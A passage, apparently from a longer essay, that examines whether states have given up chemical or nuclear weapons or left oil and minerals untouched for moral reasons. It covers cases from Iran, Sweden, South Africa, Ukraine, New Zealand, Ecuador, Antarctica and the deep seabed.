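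Richard Price puts more emphasis on moral objections. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he traces the special horror of gas partly to a conference at The Hague in 1899, where governments banned gas shells before anyone had an effective one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of gas in war, although many countries reserved the right to retaliate. High explosives and flamethrowers also killed people horribly, but they carried no such stigma. Price's argument helps explain why soldiers and politicians treated any use of gas as a clear break with the rules, and why armies had a reason not to base their plans on it.

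These explanations are compatible. The norm helped keep gas out of military plans, and armies without such plans had little wish to test the enemy's ability to retaliate. But this makes it doubtful that any state sacrificed much for principle, since military leaders such as Churchill's chiefs of staff did not want to use gas.

The Pacific war in 1945 was a harder test of moral limits, because Japan could do little to retaliate against American cities. In May General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested using gas against Japanese troops who refused to surrender. Some of his colleagues disliked the idea, and the army had few gas weapons nearby. The United States had still not used gas when the war ended that August. But it had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, a new and far deadlier weapon that no treaty mentioned.

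The American rule on gas was not very firm either. The plan that Eisenhower's council approved in 1953 would have begun with mustard gas, only eight years after the United States had avoided using it against Japan. Bush's private decision in 1990 was much stricter, ruling out chemical weapons even as a reply to chemical attack. He could do this because the United States had the stronger army and plenty of other ways to punish Iraq.

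### Iran under gas attack

Iran had no such advantage. Iraq invaded it in 1980, began using mustard gas on a large scale in 1983, and added nerve agents in 1984. Gas killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, but most governments did little about them, and the Geneva Protocol gave Iran no protection in practice. Because Iraq was already using gas, fear of provoking a gas war could not explain any Iranian restraint. Iran would be a much stronger case than any American one if it could have replied in kind and refused on principle.

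The main evidence that it did so comes from Mohsen Rafighdoost, who was minister of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army, for much of the war. In a 2014 interview with the journalist Gareth Porter, published in Foreign Policy, he said he had twice asked Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, for permission to develop chemical weapons, and that Khomeini had refused both times because Islam forbade them. Rafighdoost was in a position to know, but he was speaking a quarter of a century later, while Iran was negotiating over its nuclear programme and citing another religious ruling as proof that it did not want a bomb.

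Other evidence conflicts with a complete prohibition. In December 1987 Iran's prime minister told parliament that the country was producing chemical weapons. In October 1988, two months after the fighting stopped, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told military officers that the war had shown how decisive such weapons could be and how little moral teachings counted once a war became serious. In 1998, after joining the treaty that bans chemical weapons, Iran acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability late in the war, but said it had dismantled it after the ceasefire without using it. The United States has since accused Iran of supplying chemical weapons to Libya in the 1980s, citing Libya's 2011 declaration that it had received them. Iran denies the accusation.

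Iran probably used chemical weapons little or not at all, even if it produced some. American officials claimed in 1988 that it had used gas, including at Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq where a gas attack killed thousands of people. In *A Poisonous Affair* (2007), Joost Hiltermann blames Iraq for Halabja and finds no convincing proof of Iranian chemical attacks. UN doctors did see Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries, but could not tell whose gas had caused them.

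Religion is only one possible reason. For most of the war Iran lacked the factories and imported chemicals to match Iraq, so it could not have used gas on a large scale. Using gas would also have weakened its complaints at the United Nations as a victim of gas attacks. By 1988 many people in Tehran feared that Iraq would fire missiles carrying gas at the capital, so Iran still had something to lose by escalating.

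On the five tests, Iran had a dangerous rival and needed a weapon to offset its disadvantage, but it is doubtful whether it had gas ready to use and whether principle held it back. Khomeini's objection may have delayed the programme by several years, which would have been a sacrifice in a war that was going badly. Iranian records from the middle of the war would be needed to settle the question, because that is when commanders were asking for gas and, by Rafighdoost's account, Khomeini was refusing it.

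## Why have states given up nuclear weapons or stopped short of building them?

A nuclear arsenal can deter an attack even while states observe the taboo on using it, so a state that goes without one gives up protection as well as firepower. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons did not, and a few had a nuclear-armed rival nearby. Some of these governments may have thought the weapons were wrong, but others relied on a powerful ally or gave in to pressure from one.

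### How many states turned back

About two-thirds of the countries that explored building nuclear weapons never acquired them, according to two similar counts. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (published summaries of the paper differ), and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang finds that at least 29 countries made some effort, 19 tried to develop bombs and 10 succeeded, according to MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*.

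Other counts use different definitions. The Carnegie Endowment lists 22 states that abandoned nuclear weapons or programmes, including some that had only considered one. The list includes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet warheads, and Iraq, which stopped only after losing a war. The Washington Institute's *The Prospects for Nuclear 'Roll Back' in Iran* (2004) counts only nine.

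Levite's influential 2002 article, *Never Say Never Again*, uses the term "nuclear reversal" for states that start towards nuclear weapons and then turn back. Many of them did not turn back completely. Levite describes a middle course, "nuclear hedging", in which a state doesn't build weapons but keeps the ability to do so fairly quickly, and so gives up less than it seems to. This may help explain Mattiacci and Jones's finding that states with the technical capacity to build weapons are more likely both to pursue them and to give them up, since such a state can reverse its decision later.

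Levite (2019) later argued in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that the counts are inflated, because intelligence agencies were often alarmist and saw plans to build weapons where governments had little or no desire for them. If he is right, many supposed reversals fail the first test, because these states gave up something they had never much wanted.

### Four explanations

The most common explanation is security. States want nuclear weapons when they face a serious threat and have no ally to deter it, and otherwise they can do without them. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister who said that building a bomb would be stupid because "We have no threats." Allies can also forbid a state from building nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) credits American pressure with ending secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s.

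Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that governments whose hold on power depends on foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would frighten away their partners, while those that rely on closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), argues that few leaders want the bomb in the first place. The exceptions combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) gives more credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members promise to do without nuclear weapons. On her account, the treaty and the diplomacy around it changed what governments thought a respectable country should do.

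Principle could play the largest part in Rublee's explanation, though a government may follow a norm only to win approval. If Hymans is right about most leaders, they did not think they were giving up much.

### Sweden

A few weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Sweden's military asked its research agency how Sweden might use the new technology. Sweden was neutral, had its own uranium and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the government designed its civilian reactors so that they could also supply plutonium for weapons. In 1954 the commander-in-chief publicly called for nuclear weapons, mainly to use against an invading army. The following year the research agency concluded that Sweden could build them if it had the plutonium, and its scientists planned for 100 weapons.

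Tage Erlander, Sweden's prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured acquiring nuclear weapons. But his Social Democratic Party was split, and its women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent. When the party's board discussed the question in February 1956, Thorsson said the federation would publicly oppose the weapons. Erlander persuaded the board to postpone a decision, and Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

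By 1958, Swedish scientists were confident that they could build a bomb. Parliament voted that July to fund only research into protection against nuclear attack, and the researchers used this as cover to keep studying weapon designs. The same year, 21 authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign. Support among Swedes for a Swedish bomb fell from 40 percent in 1957 to 17 percent by 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 percent.

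The armed forces were also losing interest. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force worried that the bomb would take funds from its new fighter aircraft. In 1965 the commander-in-chief left the decision to the politicians and asked only for money to continue research.

American policy also discouraged Sweden from building a bomb. By 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb, and its sales of missile systems to Sweden gave it leverage. It also cut the price of enriched uranium for reactors, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. Sweden's own reactor design, which was better suited to making plutonium, then became too expensive to keep for civilian power alone.

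It is less clear what protection the United States offered. In a 1960 paper, the National Security Council said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Wennstrom, writing in The Spectator, says the United States promised a nuclear guarantee. But Jonter says there is no evidence that the Americans ever told the Swedish government they intended to help. Swedish commanders apparently guessed it from a change in American attitudes, and came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. This made it easier for them and for the Conservative Party to give up the bomb.

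Erlander's own final reason was prudence. In 1961 he told his foreign minister that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that when Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, it could have produced weapons within a few years. It still lacked a plant to extract plutonium and a reliable supply of heavy water for its reactors.

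The evidence from the 1960s therefore points mainly to security and American influence, though the fuel price, which Solingen's theory would stress, also played a part. From 1956 to 1958, however, the military agreed that it wanted the bomb, supporters slightly outnumbered opponents in the polls, and Sweden had no reason to think the Americans would defend it. The main reason Erlander waited was that a decision either way threatened to split his party, largely because Thorsson's wing would not accept the weapons. Her side won only a delay, but by the end of it the generals no longer thought the bomb was worth the money.

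### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Jo and Gartzke date the programme to 1971–1990. By 1989 the government had finished six devices and begun a seventh, and had kept the details secret from almost everyone else. It planned to reveal the weapons to Western governments if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, hoping to frighten them into helping.

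That threat came from Angola, where Cuba had about 50,000 troops. In December 1988 Cuba, Angola and South Africa signed an agreement that sent the Cubans home and led to independence for Namibia, which South Africa had ruled. F. W. de Klerk became president the following September and soon ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk waited until March 1993 to tell parliament that the bombs had existed. He said they had become superfluous and were an obstacle to the country's foreign relations.

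His explanation fits the dates well. It supports the security theory, and Solingen's too, since de Klerk wanted to end the sanctions over apartheid. Many people also suspect that the white government did not want the African National Congress to inherit the bomb. De Klerk denied this, and his government destroyed many of the programme's records, so the suspicion is hard to test. If it is true, de Klerk was keeping a weapon from his successors at home, much as the Tokugawa shoguns may have kept better guns from the regional lords.

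De Klerk told The Atlantic in 2017 that he had objected morally to the weapons, finding it unspeakable to think of destroying a city in a neighbouring country. But he had known of the programme as a minister and gone along with it while the war in Angola lasted. South Africa also kept the enriched uranium from the weapons, under international inspection. It is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons that it had built and controlled itself, but it did so when it needed them least.

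### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, with about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers and several thousand smaller weapons. The smaller weapons went to Russia within months, and Moscow kept the launch codes. According to HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, Ukraine did not have operational control of the weapons in Soviet times but could have developed them into an independent programme.

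At first, Ukraine's refusal of nuclear weapons looked like a matter of principle. In July 1990, before independence and only four years after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, its parliament declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire them. Self-interest also played a part, because many supporters of independence saw the weapons as a tie to Moscow.

After independence, many members of Ukraine's parliament had second thoughts about giving the warheads to Russia, where some politicians wanted to use them against Ukraine. But Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and the United States made clear that good relations depended on disarmament. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand the warheads over in return for nuclear fuel, debt relief and American aid. That December it joined the NPT, and the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia promised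 to respect Ukraine's independence and borders. Ukraine had asked for security guarantees but got "assurances", because the Americans did not want to commit to fighting. The last warheads left in 1996.

John Mearsheimer argued in Foreign Affairs in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, since it could not defend itself against Russia without one and no one else would defend it. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it.

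Later events have supported Mearsheimer's warning, but Ukraine gave up the chance of having a deterrent later rather than a working one. It would have had to break Russian control of the warheads and learn to service them without Russian parts. The missiles were built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine would probably have needed years to solve these problems, with little money or Western help, while Russia looked for a way to stop it. Herzog (2025) observes in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that renouncing nuclear weapons is a risk for every state because nobody can predict future threats. Few states have suffered as much from taking that risk as Ukraine, and the chance it gave up now looks much more valuable than most governments thought in 1994.

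Norms partly explain Ukraine's decision. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the historian Mariana Budjeryn shows how the NPT limited what Ukraine could plausibly claim, since the treaty did not allow for new nuclear states. But Ukraine was bargaining for fuel, money and promises, and most of its leaders did not think they were making a moral sacrifice. This was a form of reciprocal restraint, and Russia later broke its side of the bargain.

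### The argument since the invasion

The war gave Ukraine's neighbours two reasons to reconsider going without nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which had none, had relied on written promises and lost territory, and Russia used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine. Doubts about American protection have made both reasons more pressing. Hultman and Norris (2026) note in *How Resilient is the Non-proliferation Norm?* that security guarantees have substantially reduced the likelihood that allies seek nuclear weapons, but are now eroding.

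Polish politicians have gone further than most. Prime Minister Donald Tusk first suggested in March 2025 that Poland could seek its own nuclear arsenal (Notes from Poland, *Poland declares interest in French nuclear deterrent or even developing its own*, 2025). A year later he said Poland would prepare for "the most autonomous actions possible" (Kosc, *Tusk hints Poland could seek own nuclear deterrent*, 2026). In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki called for a security strategy based on nuclear potential, though he wanted it to respect international rules (Mediafax, *Polonia ar trebui să dezvolte apărarea nucleară, ca răspuns la amenințările Rusiei*). His predecessor, Andrzej Duda, told Euronews (2026) in September that he would like Poland to have nuclear weapons.

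The Polish government has been more cautious. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski responded to Nawrocki by pointing out that Poland had signed the NPT (Refresher's *Prezident Nawrocki žiada jadrové zbrane pre Poľsko. Majú ich chrániť pred Ruskom*). In August 2026 a deputy defence minister said that Poland did not even want allied warheads on its territory, and the president's office criticised him (Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026)). Finland, by contrast, announced plans in early 2026 to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons.

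France has offered other Europeans an alternative to building their own nuclear weapons. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and might temporarily station nuclear aircraft abroad (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). Germany, Poland and Sweden were among the first countries to join the scheme, which includes consultations and joint exercises but gives them no control over the weapons.

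The best recent survey of the debate is *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (August 2026), from SWP, a German foreign policy institute. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany are asking whether their countries might need nuclear options that do not depend on the United States or France, and people have raised the same possibility for Ukraine. But SWP knows of no American ally that has decided to build a bomb, and finds no evidence that the European countries are making technical preparations for one. In East Asia, South Korea and Japan are hedging more than abstaining. Public debate about nuclear weapons has grown in both countries. The United States now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel for civilian purposes, which would shorten its path to a weapon. Japan has long been able to do both.

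The NPT's members met in New York in spring 2026 and failed, for the third conference in a row, to agree on a final document, but most delegations defended the treaty in their closing statements. SWP thinks the treaty survives because each member forgoes nuclear weapons expecting its neighbours to do the same, and because nearly every government wants few states to have them. This is another case of reciprocal restraint, and it appears to be holding up better than critics expected. Poland and Finland have stayed in the NPT even though they have left the treaty against landmines.

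The current debate mostly supports the security explanation. The countries asking whether they need a bomb are the ones that feel threatened and have begun to doubt their protector. Their politicians argue about cost, law and deterrence, but seldom about whether it would be wrong to threaten millions of civilians.

### New Zealand

New Zealand voluntarily gave up an American security guarantee. It had no nuclear programme, but it had been allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty since 1951. In 1984 voters elected David Lange's Labour government, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country. In February 1985 the government refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, a destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons, because the United States would not say whether it was carrying any. Parliament made the policy law in 1987.

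In 1986 the United States suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand. It also shared less intelligence and ended joint exercises, though it did not restrict trade. New Zealanders knew the alliance was at stake. In a poll for the government that year, most people wanted both the alliance and the ban, and a little over half preferred the alliance if they had to choose.

Lange defended the policy in a televised debate at Oxford in 1985, arguing that nuclear weapons were morally indefensible. The policy had other motives too. French nuclear tests in the Pacific had angered people for years, and some feared that visiting warships would make their harbours a target. Lange's officials had privately looked for a ship that both governments could accept, but party activists objected. His government was also carrying out free-market reforms that many of these activists hated, so it had good reason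 to give them something they wanted.

Norms and domestic politics explain New Zealand's policy better than the other theories do, but the country could act on them because it was secure. No hostile power was nearby, and Australia remained an ally. In terms of the two-state game, the ocean gave New Zealand a security margin, and no rival gained much from its choice. The policy has lasted, however. The main opposition party accepted it in 1990 and kept it once in office, although repealing it would have pleased Washington.

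### Which case comes closest

| Country | Was it valuable? | Was it available? | Was there a rival? | Did principle make the difference? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes in the 1950s, doubtful by 1965 | Within a few years | The Soviet Union | It delayed the decision | Since 1968 |
| South Africa | Much less after 1988 | Yes | A fading one | Little sign of it | Since 1991 |
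| Ukraine | Yes, as a future deterrent | Only with years of work | Russia | Partly in 1990, little by 1994 | Yes, even after the invasion |
| New Zealand | Moderately | Yes | None nearby | Yes | Since 1984 |

Sweden comes closest to having acted on principle while under threat. People who thought nuclear weapons were wrong stopped the government from choosing them, even though its generals still wanted them and there was a nuclear-armed rival across the sea. New Zealand had a clearer moral motive but faced hardly any danger, while Ukraine, which faced far more, made its decision mostly as part of a bargain.

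Even so, Sweden is a weaker case than Britain's abolition of the slave trade. The moral campaigners never had to overcome a united military, because the military changed its mind first. By the time Sweden signed away the option, its commanders also believed the United States would protect Sweden. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, and its politicians are discussing nuclear options again. Wennstrom points out that the NPT lets a member withdraw if its supreme interests are in danger.

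## Have states left valuable natural resources untouched on principle?

Leaving oil or metal in the ground usually risks only a state's money, while going without nuclear weapons may risk its survival, so principled restraint ought to be more common with natural resources than with weapons. Several governments have promised to leave resources untouched, usually to protect a wilderness or the climate.

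A country's restraint over its own oil hardly tests the "if we don't, they will" argument, because no foreign company can take what it leaves in the ground. The country loses income while it waits, but a later government can still drill, and its rivals gain very little because other producers sell only slightly more. Restraint on a shared continent or seabed tests the argument directly, because another state can take and keep whatever the first one leaves.

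### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil

Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, is home to the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two Indigenous peoples who avoid contact with outsiders. Part of the park lies above three oil fields that together form Block 43. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave this oil in the ground if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion. Mongabay's *Ecuador referendum halts oil extraction in Yasuni National Park* (2023) describes this sum as the revenue Ecuador would lose, but Correa planned to collect about half of the lost revenue and have Ecuadorians bear the rest.

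By August 2013 Ecuador had received about $13 million, less than half of one percent of what Correa had asked for. He cancelled the offer, complaining that the world had failed Ecuador, and the state oil company, Petroecuador, began pumping in 2016. Donors had been reluctant because no Ecuadorian president could promise that a later one would not drill, and Germany's development minister did not want to set a precedent of paying countries for doing nothing.

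A government that leaves its oil in the ground only if someone pays is selling something, even at half price. Correa offered to forgo half the oil's value, which would have been a real sacrifice, worth up to half a percent of Ecuador's national income each year if the payments were spread over thirteen years. But he never made that sacrifice, because he was unwilling to bear the whole loss when the money didn't come.

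In a referendum in August 2023, after a decade of lawsuits by campaigners, 58.95 percent of voters chose to keep the oil in the ground without compensation. Petroecuador had warned that this would cost the country $13.8 billion over twenty years. The vote comes much closer to Kaufmann and Pape's definition of a costly moral action than Correa's offer did, since Ecuadorians knew the decision would cost money and that most of them would bear part of the cost through lost public revenue. The burden was uneven, however. Mongabay reports that 16 Indigenous communities in and around the park voted against the ban because the oil industry had brought them work and development.

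### What Ecuador has shut down

Before the vote, the Constitutional Court ruled that if the ban passed, the government must stop production and close every well by 31 August 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ecuadorian rights group files case to enforce Amazon oil referendum* (2025). The government closed the first of 247 wells that month. Engineering News' *Ecuador starts to shut down oil drilling on nature reserve* reports that the government expected to take about five and a half years to close them all. The government asked the court for the extra time, as ABC News' *Ecuador's citizens voted to stop oil drilling in heart of Amazon* describes, while some 700 million barrels remained in the ground.

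Progress since then has been slow. Petroecuador said it closed ten wells in 2024 and would close another 48 in 2025, according to AméricaEconomía's *Yasuní ITT* (2025). But Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador officials ignore rainforest protection referendum* (2025) cites a government figure of only five wells closed in 2024. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop operations in the block, in a ruling made public in March 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador government defies court ordered oil ban* (2026) found that extraction was continuing.

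On 5 September 2026 Block 43 produced 39,852 barrels, between 8 and 9 percent of the national total, according to Infobae's *Una falla en un fusible paralizó 161 pozos* (2026). That was slightly less than the roughly 44,000 barrels a day it produced in early 2025, but ageing oil fields decline anyway. On 6 September a faulty fuse set off an emergency system that shut 161 wells, many more than the government had closed in the first two years after the vote. Petroecuador hurried to reopen them.

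Closing hundreds of wells safely takes years, which partly excuses the government's delay, but it could have stopped pumping long before it removed the equipment. In January 2024, during a wave of gang violence, President Daniel Noboa suggested postponing the closure to help pay for security. Two years later, his government extended a Chinese company's contract for another oil block close to the park until 2040, with five new wells, according to Teleamazonas' *Ecuador extiende hasta 2040 el contrato con la petrolera* (2026). The referendum did not cover that block, but the extension suggests that the government wants to produce more oil.

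At $60 a barrel, Block 43 earns nearly $900 million a year before costs, or about 0.7 percent of Ecuador's national income. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost more than twice that share each year through its campaign against the slave trade, but Ecuador is much poorer and heavily indebted. The oil was valuable and available, and principle clearly decided the vote. The case still fails the fifth test, because the state has not yet done what its citizens voted for.

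### New Zealand's seven-year ban

In April 2018 Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, announced that her government would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. She had earlier called climate change her generation's "nuclear-free moment", a reference to the policy that had lost the country its alliance with the United States. Parliament passed the ban into law that November.

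The ban left existing permits in place, including 22 for offshore exploration, and companies that found oil or gas under them could produce it for decades. Exploration also continued on land in Taranaki, the country's main oil and gas region. Officials estimated that the government would probably lose NZ$7.9 billion in revenue by 2050, though their range was extremely wide because nobody knew what companies would have found. Spread over the period, that is about 0.1% of national income a year.

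The officials also warned that the ban might increase the world's emissions. New Zealand used much of its gas to make methanol, and if that industry closed, factories abroad that ran on coal might make the methanol instead. This is a version of the "if we don't, they will" argument, though the objection is that restraint would achieve nothing, not that it would strengthen a rival. The argument doesn't make the ban less principled, because a person can refuse to take part in something harmful even if someone else will do it. But it does weaken the case for refusing if the aim was to reduce the harm.

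By 2024 New Zealand was running short of gas because production from its old fields had fallen faster than expected. A dry winter that year also reduced hydroelectric power, which pushed electricity prices so high in August that some factories stopped work. A conservative coalition had won the 2023 election promising to end the ban, arguing that it had frightened investors away and that the country needed gas for secure and affordable energy. Parliament repealed the ban in July 2025. Shane Jones, the minister responsible for the repeal, had belonged to the government that introduced the ban.

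The ban probably caused little of the shortage, because a new offshore field usually takes ten years or more to find and develop, and companies could still explore under their existing permits. They had drilled some disappointing wells and given up many of those permits. The government may be right that the ban also discouraged investment in the old fields, since companies could see the direction of policy. The government offered NZ$200 million to share the risk of new gas projects, which suggests lifting the ban was not enough to bring the companies back.

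New Zealand repealed the ban because of domestic worries about energy and prices, much as Britain dropped its duties on slave-grown sugar in 1846. No foreign power forced the repeal, and none stood to take the gas left in the ground. Unlike the nuclear-free policy, the ban never won over the main opposition party. Labour promised to restore it if it returned to power, so companies considering a thirty-year investment had reason to hesitate even after the repeal.

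### How the Antarctic mining treaty collapsed

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, but most others do not recognise the claims. A 1959 treaty set the dispute aside so that scientists could work there in peace, but it did not mention minerals. In June 1988, after years of negotiation, 33 countries agreed on a convention to regulate mining there if anyone found minerals worth extracting.

The convention would have kept each area closed to mining until the members unanimously agreed to open it, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress. But environmental groups objected to any treaty that made mining possible. *Death of a Treaty* (Waller, 1989) describes the explorer Jacques Cousteau as an especially effective campaigner, whose foundation collected a million signatures in France. All seven claimants had to ratify the convention before it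 could take effect, so any one of them could block it.

France withdrew its support for the convention in April 1989. On 22 May Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign it and would seek a complete ban on mining instead. He told reporters that this would be an "extremely hard row to hoe", according to PM Transcripts' *Transcript of Joint News Conference* (1989). When one asked what would happen if Australia ended up with neither a convention nor a ban, he replied that every strategy had risks. His foreign minister, Gareth Evans, conceded that the convention was better than no protection at all.

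The United States and Britain opposed a ban. The State Department thought mining was inevitable and preferred to regulate it, while Britain did not want to give up minerals that might become scarce. New Zealand's Chris Beeby, who had led the negotiations, called the Australian idea an "unachievable utopia". The Office of Technology Assessment's report on the convention, *Summary, Issues, and Options* (1989), concluded that a ban had no chance unless every state that wanted access to the minerals changed its policy.

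Those states changed their policies within two years. In 1990 the US Congress forbade Americans to mine in Antarctica while negotiations for a new agreement continued. In October 1991 the treaty members met in Madrid to sign a protocol that banned mining. Nineteen states had signed the old convention but none had ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*.

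Australia's motives were mixed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in March 1989 led the opposition leader, John Howard, to oppose the convention, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. Hawke's party then won a close election in March 1990 with help from environmentalist voters. These voters were in a similar position to Britain's Dissenters after 1832, whom neither main party could risk offending.

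Australia also had material reasons to dislike the convention. It exports minerals, and its Treasury had objected to the convention over revenue and subsidies. It claims 42 percent of Antarctica, and ratifying would have meant accepting that it had no exclusive right to the minerals there. Jackson (2023), in a thesis based on Australian government records, argues that nobody could have predicted or arranged the combination of events and people behind the reversal.

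Even so, moral and environmental objections were probably decisive. Australia had helped to negotiate the convention and expected its closest allies to oppose it. Without public feeling about the wilderness, its government would have had little reason to embarrass itself by reversing its position.

### What the ban covers and how it could end

In a single sentence, Article 7 of the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban took effect in 1998 and has no end date. Many news reports say that it expires in 2048, but the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that it does not.

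The consultative parties, the treaty members with voting rights, can change the protocol at any time if they all agree. After 2048, fifty years from when it took effect, any one of them can also demand a conference to review it. To lift the ban, the conference would have to follow these steps:

1. It would have to propose a binding set of rules for deciding whether and how anyone could mine.
2. A majority of all the protocol's members would have to approve, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991.
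3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would then have to ratify the change, including every one of those that had held that status in 1991.

Every consultative party from 1991 would therefore keep a veto. But the United States insisted on a way to withdraw. If a conference approves a change that has not taken effect within three years, any member can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. A state could not become free to mine this way before about 2053, and it could not do so alone, because a majority would first have to approve the change.

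The members have repeatedly said they want to keep the ban. They reaffirmed it unanimously in 2016 on an American initiative, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016), and again in the Helsinki Declaration of 2023. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* notes that the declaration is not binding and that the ban could still come under pressure. Some members have left open the possibility of exploiting Antarctica's resources. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) cites statements of interest from Russia, China and Belarus.

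The exception for research makes such statements harder to judge. Scientists mapping the rock beneath the seabed may be studying the continent's history or looking for oil, and they use much the same equipment for both. Nixon's order on biological weapons also left a loophole for research. But mining would be very hard to hide, and the protocol gives inspectors access to every station, ship and aircraft. Each member can therefore be fairly sure that the others are not mining, which makes it easier to refrain from mining too.

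### What Antarctica's minerals were worth

In 1989 the only large deposits anyone had found in Antarctica were coal and iron ore, both plentiful in places that were easier to mine. People who wanted to open the continent could point to a 1970s estimate, cited by Waller, of up to 45 billion barrels of oil under the western continental shelf, but the Office of Technology Assessment said that such estimates rested on virtually no data. Because Antarctica is the stormiest and most isolated place on earth, only a field of at least 500 million barrels would have been worth developing. The office did not expect any oil production for thirty years, if ever.

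In 1991, then, the members gave up almost nothing they could have sold, but they did give up the chance of a discovery, which was worth something to countries that planned decades ahead. Australia gave up more of this chance than most. Two of the four offshore areas that the Office of Technology Assessment thought most interesting, Prydz Bay and the Wilkes Land margin, lie mainly off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims.

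The chance to extract Antarctic oil and gas may be worth more now. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard that Russian surveys indicated about 500 billion barrels of oil and gas around Antarctica. Nobody can confirm that figure without drilling, and even if that much exists, it might be too expensive to extract.

The Antarctic ban is a strong case on rivalry, since the Soviet Union and the United States both accepted it, and on durability, but a weak one on value and availability. It is also a case of reciprocal restraint. Australia and France took a moral position and used their vetoes to make everyone else negotiate. This was brave diplomacy, but it did not require them to fall behind, because they did not offer to leave the minerals to anyone who wanted them.

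### The race for the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps called nodules cover parts of the deep ocean floor. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, which manufacturers use in batteries and steel. The richest known area lies in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining there on behalf of humanity. It has issued exploration contracts, but by the end of its 2025 meetings, after more than ten years of work, it had not agreed on rules for commercial mining.

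The nodules took millions of years to form, and biologists know little about the animals that live among them. In 2022 a few governments, several of them Pacific island states, called for a halt to mining. By mid-2025 nearly forty governments, including France, Germany, Britain, Canada, Brazil and New Zealand, supported a ban, a moratorium or a "precautionary pause".

Most of these countries had little to lose because they had no seabed mining industry. France and Germany gave up more, since both hold exploration contracts, but they have kept those contracts and could change their minds later, like the nuclear hedgers that Levite describes. The countries' reasons also combine principle with prudence. Damage to the deep sea would mostly harm other species and future generations, but Pacific islanders also fear for the tuna they depend on.

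The United States never joined the Law of the Sea convention. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up licences, under a 1980 US law, for American companies to mine the international seabed. One of the order's stated aims was to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US government combined the application processes for exploration and mining, and the company applied again for a larger area. It says it expects to begin commercial production in late 2027.

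China replied that the American order violated international law, but its position is less principled than that suggests. It holds more exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority than any other country and has not joined the calls for a pause. In February 2025 it signed an agreement on seabed minerals with the Cook Islands, a Pacific state with nodules in its waters. The United States announced talks with the same government six months later.

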